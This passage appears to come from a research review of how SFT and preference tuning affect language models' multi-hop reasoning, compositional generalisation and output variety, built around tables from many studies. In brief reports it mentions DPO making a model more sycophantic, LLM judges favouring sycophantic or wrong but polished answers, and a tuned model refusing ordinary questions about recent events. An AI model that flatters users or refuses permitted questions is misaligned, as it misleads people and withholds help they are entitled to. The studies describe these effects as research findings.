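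To connect the theorem to reasoning, they looked at backtracking, where a model stops, expresses doubt about an earlier step and tries again. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as the rater. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether it was given the standard instructions for raters or a single terse question.

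A rater who sees two correct answers has good reason to prefer the shorter one, though. The test left out the cases that matter, where backtracking corrected an answer that would otherwise have been wrong. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a model on the resulting preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash, their example of a model that backtracks without special training for it, is a released model that had presumably been through preference tuning and still backtracked. Preference training could plausibly weaken long written reasoning in the way they describe, but the argument has little bearing on a model that must answer at once and so can't backtrack.

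### Whether a learned reward carries over to new prompts

The formula for π* applies to one prompt at a time, but the claim about rigid mappings concerns prompts that training never covered. The model's answers to those prompts depend on how the learned reward extends to them.

DPO seems to do somewhat worse than RLHF in this respect. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with a separately trained reward model. They used two Gemma models and a Mistral model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained each on one set of human or AI preferences, and checked how often it picked the preferred answer in five other sets. On familiar data the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On unfamiliar data the separate model was more accurate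 in over 90% of them, but the margins were small, with the implicit reward less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Small differences can still build up when a developer uses the reward to label new training data. One DPO-trained Gemma model beat GPT-4's answers 10.1% of the time. Two more rounds of training raised this to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

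These tests covered chat, instructions and summaries but not reasoning. They also measured how well a model judges existing answers. A model could rank the worse of two summaries higher and still be able to link Nadia to Odersky.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic result in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They prove a bound on the gap between the trained model and the best possible one. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve it. The bound also holds for models that learn by small steps in the usual way, with an extra term that shrinks as training goes on.

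This result depends heavily on three assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. Training must have access to the true rewards rather than inferring them from comparisons. The features of the training prompts must come to cover the whole feature space as n grows.

The two theoretical results are compatible because Li and colleagues assume that training has numerical rewards, which Zhao and colleagues say rankings don't provide.

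The coverage assumption matters most for composition. If a two-hop question had only the features of its two hops, training on the separate hops would cover the combination, and a good reward would carry over, but if the combination has features of its own, training may never have covered them. The bound also concerns average performance over prompts like those in training, so a model could satisfy it and still fail on rare new combinations.

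### Transfer and variety, measured together

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference. It compared SFT and RLHF models on inputs unlike their training data. It also included best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs, but its outputs were much less varied. In summaries from 7-billion-parameter models, RLHF reduced the variety of both wording and meaning.

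Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give newer and more detailed figures in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They applied SFT and five preference methods to two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The largest shift was in summarising, where they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. The table shows how often Llama's summaries won when all its training used Reddit posts. PPO and GRPO are both versions of RLHF here because they use a reward model trained on preferences.

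| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The three preference-tuned models did about equally well on news, and all did far better than SFT alone. These figures suggest that preference tuning left the model better able to handle unfamiliar articles. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps between Reddit and news results that DPO over-specialises and that GRPO prevents this, but DPO's gap is large mainly because it did so well on Reddit posts.

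A DPO model trained on engineering answers showed some signs of rigid behaviour when tested on cooking questions. Asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, it explained that they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, while the base model said that they flavour the gravy. Most scores barely changed between the two subjects, but the DPO model lost 3.8 points when the judge was told to penalise answers in the wrong style. The model trained with SFT alone lost 3.0, so most of this drop probably came from before the preference stage.

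Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and computing how far apart their meanings were, where 0 means identical. The Llama model with SFT on Reddit posts scored 0.46. DPO reduced this to 0.24, and ORPO, a related method that also learns from fixed pairs, scored 0.32. Changing the SFT data had a similar effect to changing the method, as SFT on a mixture of Reddit posts and news scored 0.31 without preference tuning.

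Training on news summaries written by a larger model removed nearly all variety from the outputs. Variety scores for the methods that learn from fixed data fell to 0.07–0.08. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries opened with "The article discusses" and then described what the author argues or advises. The larger model's summaries followed this pattern at almost the same rate, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries.

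This is about the closest any of these experiments came to a fixed template. Yet the same models had some of the highest win rates on news, at 78.5% for DPO and 83.4% for SFT. They had trained on news, so these rates don't show transfer to a new domain, but they do show that a model's individual answers can improve while it becomes much more repetitive. The judge compares summaries one at a time, so its verdicts don't account for repetition across them. In a check on the questions about engineering and cooking, it agreed with people 62–80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

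Karouzos and colleagues didn't test reasoning, and they caution that it may respond differently.

### What counts as variety

A measure of variety can also mislead if it counts bad answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They counted only programs that ran without errors, and treated two programs as different only if their outputs differed.

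By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more variety than SFT or base models because many more of their programs worked, even though those working programs repeated each other more often. For instance, a model with 28 working programs, 14 of them different, has more usable variety than one with 8 working programs that are all different.

The advantage over SFT came mostly from models trained with reinforcement learning. DPO alone made a statistically significant difference on creative writing but not on programs (p = 0.27). The reinforcement-learning models in that comparison appear to be from the Tülu 3 family, whose last training stage, RLVR, rewards answers that a program can verify. The programming result may therefore come more from RLVR than from preference tuning.

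Chat models recover some of the lost variety when they are prompted without their usual template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without this template. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, its variety score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The other four models also wrote more varied stories without the template, although a few of the other tasks showed no gain.

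The weights didn't change, so training had hidden much of this variety without destroying it. Preference tuning wasn't necessary for the effect, because a Tülu 3 model fine-tuned only with SFT also showed it. That model's score on the same stories rose from 0.39 to 0.56. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise reports that SFT and reward-based training both affect variety, but in different ways depending on whether one measures each token choice or the finished outputs.

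Yun and colleagues found that scores on the GSM8K reasoning test depended on using the same format in testing as in fine-tuning, while scores on knowledge tests depended on it much less. This resembles the card-game result, in which models failed when their instructions changed, but again the training was SFT.

### From less varied to less able to combine facts

None of these studies measures whether a model that loses variety also loses the ability to combine facts, and losing one doesn't imply losing the other. A model that chains facts perfectly would answer 1851 every time someone asked when the author of *Frankenstein* died, so its answers wouldn't vary at all. A model that named a random year each time would give varied answers, but they would nearly always be wrong.

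Most of the scores above compare repeated answers to the same prompt, whereas composition requires correct answers to different prompts. A model could therefore answer each question the same way every time and still handle thousands of new combinations.

Shi and colleagues come closest to linking the variety of a model's answers to how well it generalises. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two similar methods, and tracked the probability each model gave to the preferred answers. Higher probabilities tended to go with better recall of facts, while slightly lower probabilities tended to go with more varied outputs and better performance on 433 new prompts, which included some reasoning questions. This fits the idea that pushing a model too hard towards particular answers favours memory over flexibility.

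But "better performance" here means a higher score from a reward model, averaged over code, reasoning, closed questions and requests for a certain length. A model could raise this score by writing more appealing answers. The team also found that more variety stops helping once the model gives too much probability to words that don't fit. The pattern is therefore an argument against over-training rather than against preference tuning itself.

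Lost variety could do more damage at a later stage of training, because GRPO needs at least one success in a group of sampled answers. If a model uses the right approach half the time, a group of eight answers will almost certainly include it. If preference training has cut that rate to 1.7%, as in the 60–40 example, only about 13% of groups will. GRPO could then fail to strengthen a skill the model still has, even if the model does no worse on ordinary questions today.

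Researchers could use soft preference learning to test directly whether reducing the variety of a model's answers harms its multi-hop reasoning, because the method can change variety while the preference data stay the same. They could train several versions of one model this way, check that each can still recall the separate facts, and compare their accuracy on two-hop questions with and without written steps. If accuracy fell along with variety, the loss of variety would be a likely cause. If accuracy stayed level, any harm from preference tuning would have to come from what the raters preferred or from how those preferences generalise to new questions.

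## Models compared before and after tuning

The simplest way to find out whether tuning weakens composition is to give a base model and its tuned version the same test. Dhar and Søgaard (2024), in *From Words to Worlds*, reported the result closest to this hypothesis. They tested 12 models from four families: Falcon, Llama 2, CodeLlama and Mistral. Each family had a base model with 7 billion parameters, its instruction-tuned version and a larger base model. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning "often has a reverse effect".

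Dhar and Søgaard tested models on how adjectives combine with nouns. They chose this because they don't regard multi-hop reasoning as compositionality in the original philosophical sense. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether tuning makes a model worse at multi-hop reasoning, such as working out when the author of *Frankenstein* died.

### Base models that were guessing

One of the tests, ANTAILS, pairs a sentence such as "The runner set a record" with "The runner set a new record", and the model has to judge whether one implies the other. Dhar and Søgaard scored it either by having the model choose between two written options or by checking which of two completions the model gave the higher probability.

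All four of the smaller base models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than chance. With written options, Falcon scored 46% after tuning, Llama 2 scored 54% and Mistral scored 30%, while CodeLlama stayed at 50%. The base models were already guessing, so they had no ability for tuning to damage. Mistral's probability score was 50% both before and after tuning, despite its fall to 30% with written options.

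On PLANE, the test with the red car and the small elephant, some base models seem to have given nearly the same answer every time. With written options, Falcon 7B was right 95% of the time for adjectives like "red", where the answer is yes, and 7% for adjectives like "small", where the answer is no. Llama 2 7B was right 3% and 98% of the time, respectively.

A constant answer averages 50% over the two kinds of adjective, so the average shows whether a model was doing anything more.

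| Model family | Written options: base | Tuned | Probabilities: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 51.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama 2 | 50.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| CodeLlama | 51.5% | 45.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Mistral | 42.5% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |

Tuning lowered every average when the models had to pick an option, but the averages based on probabilities stayed near 50%. This suggests that tuning changed how the models responded to the prompt more than what they knew about adjectives. All the models got similar plain prompts, which may have disadvantaged the tuned ones, since tuned models can do worse outside the format they were tuned on.

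The table leaves out a third kind of adjective, such as "alleged". The probability scores for these changed by at most 10 points, except for Llama 2's, which fell from 88% to 32%. That drop could be real damage, but many other results show none.

Tuning even seemed to help on CompComb, which checks, for example, whether a model's internal representation of "coat" is closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat" (a traitor). In the final layer, all four tuned models beat their base versions by 5 to 8 points, although the test has only a few dozen items.

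### A fall from 78 to 18

In March 2026, Dhar and colleagues published a follow-up with much larger drops. It used Llama 2 and CodeLlama again and replaced the other two families with Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. The three tests were:

- **AddOne:** "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested.
- **PLANE:** This is the same test as in 2024, with the red car and the small elephant.
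- **CompComb:** The model now has to say whether "trenchcoat" or "turncoat" is closer in meaning to "coat".

The table shows each base model's score, followed by the score of its tuned version. The first two tests use weighted F1, and CompComb uses the percentage correct.

| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.97 → 18.01 | 36.70 → 33.73 | 66.67 → 72.59 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 → 75.36 | 33.33 → 42.67 | 95.56 → 71.11 |
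| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 → 20.87 | 33.33 → 34.57 | 77.04 → 73.34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 → 29.61 | 33.33 → 33.33 | 77.04 → 73.33 |

After tuning, three of the four models scored far lower on AddOne, while CodeLlama's score hardly changed. Llama 2 improved slightly on CompComb, from 90 to 98 correct answers out of 135 (45 items with three prompts each).

Dhar and colleagues trained classifiers on every fifth layer of the models. The classifiers predicted the right answers better than chance, and about equally well before and after tuning. These results would fit a hidden ability, but the repeated scores of 78.49 and 33.33 are a reason to doubt that the models had one.

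### What a constant answer scores

F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 does the same for "no" and averages the two results according to how common each answer is.

Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, and that answer is correct for a fraction p of the items. Its precision for that answer is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 for the other answer is zero. The weighted score is therefore

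p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

If the two answers are equally common, p is 0.5 and the score is 0.5/1.5, or 33.33%. Five of the 12 models in the follow-up scored exactly 33.33% on PLANE, including Gemma 2 2B before and after tuning.

For AddOne, a score of 78.49 corresponds to p ≈ 0.853. This balance is inferred from the scores, because Dhar and colleagues don't report how common each answer is. It fits well, since one part of the AddOne dataset has 387 items, and a constant answer that is right for 330 of them scores exactly 78.49. With that balance, other ways of ignoring the sentence would score as follows.

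| Behaviour | AddOne score |
|---|---|
| Always give the commoner answer | 78.5 |
| Toss a coin | about 57 |
| Give the rarer answer nine times in ten, at random | about 19 |
| Always give the rarer answer | 3.8 |

A model that lost its understanding of adjectives and started guessing would score about 57. Llama 2's score of 18 is far lower, which suggests that tuning switched its usual answer from the common one to the rare one. Some replies may also have contained neither option, which the scoring counts as wrong.

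The same drop occurs without any tuning. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored 12.62 on AddOne, lower than any of the tuned models. The untuned CodeLlama 13B and Gemma 2 9B scored 54.92 and 59.76, close to chance. Low scores on AddOne therefore do not necessarily show a loss of composition, because the same reasoning would imply that making a model larger sometimes destroys the ability as thoroughly as tuning does.

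AddOne therefore seems to measure mostly which answer a model favours. Using classifiers doesn't solve this problem, because a classifier could score 78.5, well above random guessing, by learning only which answer is more common. That shortcut doesn't work on PLANE, where the two answers seem to be equally common, but a classifier could still learn that "red" usually goes with yes and "small" with no. It could use either shortcut without combining an adjective with a noun.

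CodeLlama's fall on CompComb, from 129 correct answers to 96, is harder to explain away. But the untuned Llama 2 13B got only 62 right, which is worse than guessing and surely not due to a failure to distinguish a turncoat from a coat. Because scores vary this much between base models, it is hard to attribute any one drop to tuning.

### Putting words in a given order

In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) asked 36 tuned models to write a sentence containing four given words in a given order. A model can't pass this test by always giving the same answer. For "dog, catch, throw, frisbee", one correct answer is "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee." The test covered 192 sets of words in all 24 possible orders, with six versions of the prompt.

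Llama 3.1 405B did best, using all four words in the right order about 74% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. When the prompt didn't mention order, these rates fell to 19% and 23%, so the models were responding to the instruction about order.

Some models wrote the same sentence whatever order the input words came in. Given "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water", Gemma 2 2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 orders of the words in one prompt. Sakai and colleagues attribute this apparently rigid mapping to word orders that are common in the training data, which could mean the pretraining data.

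The models also received an example that works for any four words: "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." A model could get a perfect score by copying this template. Llama 3.1 405B improved to 88%, but most models got worse, and Mistral 7B fell from 41% to 22%. The models often wrote ordinary sentences instead of using the template, so their tendency to use natural word order was stronger than their tendency to copy the prompt.

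Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, so the test compares two tuning recipes on the same base model. The choice of recipe affected how often the models included the words much more than how often they put them in the right order. Tülu 3 used all four words 90% of the time and Llama 3.1 Instruct 72%, but they got the order right only 28% and 23% of the time. These results don't show what tuning itself changed, because the base models in a pilot study failed to follow the instructions at all and often wrote nonsense.

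### Maths problems with and without worked examples

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the prompt asked for reasoning but gave no examples. The largest drop from base to tuned was 32.67%, for Llama 3 70B. When the prompt included worked examples, the tuned models matched or beat the base models.

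This suggests that tuning hid the ability without destroying it. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than their own reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong, because a few examples can show a model how to present an answer but can't teach it arithmetic. Part of the gap might come from how the scoring recognises a final answer. Base models also did better on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, so the problem may not be limited to one test.

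The effect of instruction tuning also depends on what the instructions ask for. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) reports the results of further SFT on models that were already instruction-tuned. After training on 52,000 mostly single-skill examples, Qwen 2.5 7B's score for following complex instructions fell from 45.4 to −11.4. Training on 4,000 examples that each combined several skills produced substantial gains instead.

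### Scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference tuning. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, can be used to isolate it because the institute published the models after each stage of training. The institute did the same with Tülu 3, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also gives results by stage.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions of the tuned model. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers more directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter models' scores on tests that need several steps. MATH, AIME and OMEGA contain maths problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of difficult tasks.

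| Test | Think: SFT | + DPO | + RL | Instruct: SFT | + DPO | + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 14.4 | 22.8 | 28.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |

DPO raised eight of these ten scores. Think's small drop on BIG-Bench Hard is about the size of the usual variation between runs, but its two-point drop on MATH is larger than that variation would explain. DPO raised all five scores for both versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. All four models improved on the logic puzzles, which is evidence that preference tuning does not generally damage multi-step reasoning.

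The Instruct gains are less impressive than they look because they follow large drops during SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that SFT for the 7B Instruct model started from the Think model, which had already been through its own SFT, and used answers without the reasoning. Over that stage, the ZebraLogic score fell from 57.9 to 18.0 and the AIME score from 57.6 to 7.2, which are among the largest drops in any of the comparisons. DPO may have helped partly by getting the model to write out more steps again.

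The Think version is a cleaner test because it wrote out its reasoning at every stage. Ettinger and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the same preferred responses, starting from an earlier Think model that averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Further SFT lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. On ZebraLogic, SFT lowered the score from 56.5 to 49.8, and DPO raised it to 60.9.

As in the Tülu 3 result, DPO improved Olmo using answers that made it worse when it was trained to imitate them. This time the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, which beat Olmo on all ten tests. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because these answers were still weaker than the ones Olmo had already trained on.

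DPO also improved the results of later reinforcement learning, which reached a ten-test average of 74.1 when it started from the DPO model and 71.9 when it started from the SFT model. With DPO, the final model scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard (86.8 against 83.2), but the two were level on ZebraLogic. Each figure comes from a single run.

The Olmo results also show that a model can become less varied in its answers without getting worse at hard problems, at least those in AIME. After DPO, the model spread its probability over fewer options, yet it solved more AIME problems than the SFT model even when both had 32 attempts.

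This is fairly good evidence that DPO can improve multi-step reasoning, but weaker evidence of what preference tuning does as developers usually practise it. In Think's preference pairs, Ettinger and colleagues treated the answer from Qwen3 32B as better than the one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. Human raters might favour short or confident answers over careful ones, and results from these pairs can't show how that would affect a model.

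The team also tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and used test scores to choose among them. They would probably have rejected a setting that damaged reasoning. The scores therefore show what preference tuning can achieve when developers select for reasoning, and a developer who selects for popularity with users might get different results.

These tests all let the model write out its reasoning, so none of them shows whether DPO affects latent reasoning.

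The stage-by-stage scores also leave out the base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models from the base model and from the Tülu 3 model at each later stage. Starting from the SFT model improved performance on reasoning by about 8.5% relative to the base model, but starting from the stages after SFT lost most of that gain. This result is less favourable to DPO and RLVR, although it measures how well a model judges answers after further training, which may have little to do with how well it reasons.

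### The alignment tax

Preference tuning can make a model worse at some tasks. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, and called the loss an "alignment tax". The test closest to composition was DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. The others included translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF stage greatly reduced the losses, so most of the tax was avoidable.

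Researchers are still studying the alignment tax with DPO. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce it by choosing the training pairs more carefully. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes it as a "task-selective capability loss", which means it affects some tasks and not others.

DPO improved the logic and most of the maths scores of Olmo 3's 7B Think model, but it lowered two scores for following instructions. The score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9, and the score on IFBench, a similar test with unfamiliar instructions, fell from 30.0 to 28.3. Following several constraints at once arguably requires some composition, so these drops are weak evidence that DPO harmed it. Reinforcement learning then raised the two scores to 88.2 and 41.6.

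Preference tuning can also make a model more sycophantic, which reasoning scores don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7B Olmo 3 model became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning didn't undo this. Such a model might chain two facts correctly and then abandon the answer because the user suggested a different one.

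Tuning can also change which facts a model recalls. On PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's score from 16.5 to 20.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 14.1. Changes like these could affect multi-hop scores on their own, so a fair comparison of training methods has to hold factual knowledge fixed.

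## Supervised fine-tuning experiments on style and reasoning

Researchers can learn what a kind of training example does by fine-tuning base models and changing only the examples. Most of these experiments use SFT without preference tuning. Many test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that abilities come from pretraining and tuning only supplies a style.

If this hypothesis is right, tuning is too shallow to teach a model to combine facts or to easily destroy that ability. It could still hide the ability, because a model that habitually answers at once will skip the steps it may need to get from *Frankenstein* to 1851.

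### The case for shallow tuning

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) stated the hypothesis and offered the first evidence for it, the Llama model tuned on 1,000 examples. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%.

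The test prompts were requests for things like recipes and parenting advice. The result shows that a few examples can make a base model pleasant to talk to, but raters' preferences on such prompts are weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been through RLHF, with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Two models tuned with SFT alone showed a similar pattern.

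This is rare direct evidence about a preference-tuned model, but it can understate the effect of tuning. Once the chat model has written "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*; she died in", the base model only has to recall a date. Whether a model writes out that first step may depend on one or two early tokens, and a single wrong token can make an answer wrong even when the rest of it matches.

### Format errors level off, reasoning errors keep falling

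Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each curve. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, and a handful of examples was never enough to reach a ceiling.

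One multi-hop question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The training response splits this into two questions, who played Archer (Shirley Temple) and then which position Temple held, before giving the answer. The team trained on 900 such questions and their 1,800 component questions, and kept another 100 two-hop questions for the test.

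GPT-4o then sorted the models' wrong answers by error type. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the models saw more data. For Llama 3 8B, total mistakes correlated almost perfectly with reasoning errors (r² = 0.99) and less closely with format errors (r² = 0.83). The continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence than these correlations, which use only four training set sizes and compare reasoning errors with a total that includes them.

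It is less clear that the models became better at combining facts. Any mistake in the steps, including naming the wrong actress, counted as a reasoning error, so some of the improvement may come from better recall.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two. The team collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and wrote a direct and a two-hop question about each. For example, one event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-hop question was who that artist's father is. They compared several ways of preparing the base model, always with the relevant event in the prompt.

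| Training before the test | Direct questions correct | Two-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 34% |
| The 1,000 LIMA examples | 58% | 48% |
| Multi-hop questions | 86% | 71% |
| The new events | 100% | 51% |
| Multi-hop questions, then the new events | 100% | 71% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both models had seen the direct questions in training and answered all of them correctly. The model with multi-hop training still scored 20 points higher on the two-hop questions. That model may have been better at recalling who Miley Cyrus's father is, but this is fairly good evidence that SFT can improve the use of new facts. Style training also raised the two-hop score, from 34% to 48%.

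The multi-hop training data contained none of the new events, so a model that had learned only fixed question-answer pairs couldn't have done this. But the model could have filled a fixed template with new names, as it could have in the test with invented people and cities.

The team saw more rigid behaviour in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's post-training. It tended to refuse questions about events after its cut-off date, and attempts to train this away damaged its behaviour, so the team left the model out. These refusals are a fairly literal example of a fixed response to a type of prompt, but they aren't a failure to combine facts, and nobody checked which stage of training caused them.

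### A judge that preferred wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples, which teach style, and others on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then compared the LIMA model's answers with those of the task-trained models, using the judging prompt from LIMA.

| Test | Measure | Style-tuned | Task-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
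| Mathematics | Preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | Correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-hop questions | Preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge chose the style-tuned model's answer on 84.4% of the problems, although that model was right on only 14.7% and the task-tuned model on 46.5%. Choosing the better-written answer is reasonable when both are wrong, but on at least 16.2% of the problems the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The task-tuned model must have been right and the style-tuned model wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the problems. The judge did not choose the style-tuned answer on only 15.6%, which leaves at least 31.8 − 15.6 = 16.2%.

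A developer who used these judgements as preference pairs would train a model to value conversational style over correct arithmetic. Preference training can also exaggerate such a bias, for example by turning a 60% preference into a 98% share of the answers. This bias is a more plausible source of harm than the loss of variety, because it makes wrong answers more likely. But the team didn't train a model on the judgements, and developers can avoid much of the problem by comparing answers in the same style or checking the results.

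Other automatic judges have similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers more than people did. Language models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

On the multi-hop questions, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model, so style doesn't always outweigh correctness in its judgements. This may be because the task-tuned maths answers were bare sub-questions and sums separated by symbols, whereas the multi-hop answers introduced their steps and ended with a full sentence. With only 100 multi-hop questions, the true accuracy gap between the two models could be from about 3 to 27 points.

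### How much a small change can do

Another way to test the hypothesis is to limit which parts of the model can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only a base Llama 2 model's output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into token probabilities. They trained it to match the probabilities of Llama 2 Chat.

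This reproduced all of the chat model's gain in safety, 78% of its gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain on grade-school maths. For the 7-billion-parameter model, maths accuracy rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, while the chat model scored 23.0%.

In one problem, a woman buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked out the cost of each item correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. Changing the style was enough to make the model multiply before adding, so style and reasoning are hard to separate when a model reasons in writing.

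Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object to defining "superficial" as "confined to the output layer". They measure how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given score. A program of 4,358 bits took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while the pretrained models they tested scored at most 29.6% without help. Reaching the best score they could get from the pretrained 7B model took about 5 million bits. After post-training, adding more than 10,000 bits made little difference, though post-training had included GSM8K examples.

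On this definition, tuning can be superficial and still greatly improve reasoning, so the rising accuracy curves don't refute the hypothesis. But superficial tuning could also do harm, because if a change of a few hundred bytes can reveal an ability, a similarly small change might hide one.

Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, test latent reasoning with prompts that contain chains such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and ask for the value of D. Thirteen base models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, at one layer of Qwen3-8B while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The adapter added less than 0.01% to the parameter count and raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

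The adapter processes each token separately and can't pass information from one line to another, so the model's original layers must do the chaining. With the same training, later pretraining checkpoints of an OLMo model followed longer chains, 23.7 lines after 336 billion tokens compared with 10.2 after 84 billion. Without the adapter, the model never reliably followed even two lines. Pretraining had evidently built an ability that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. The prompt contained every link in these chains, however, so the result is weaker evidence about chaining facts that a model must recall.

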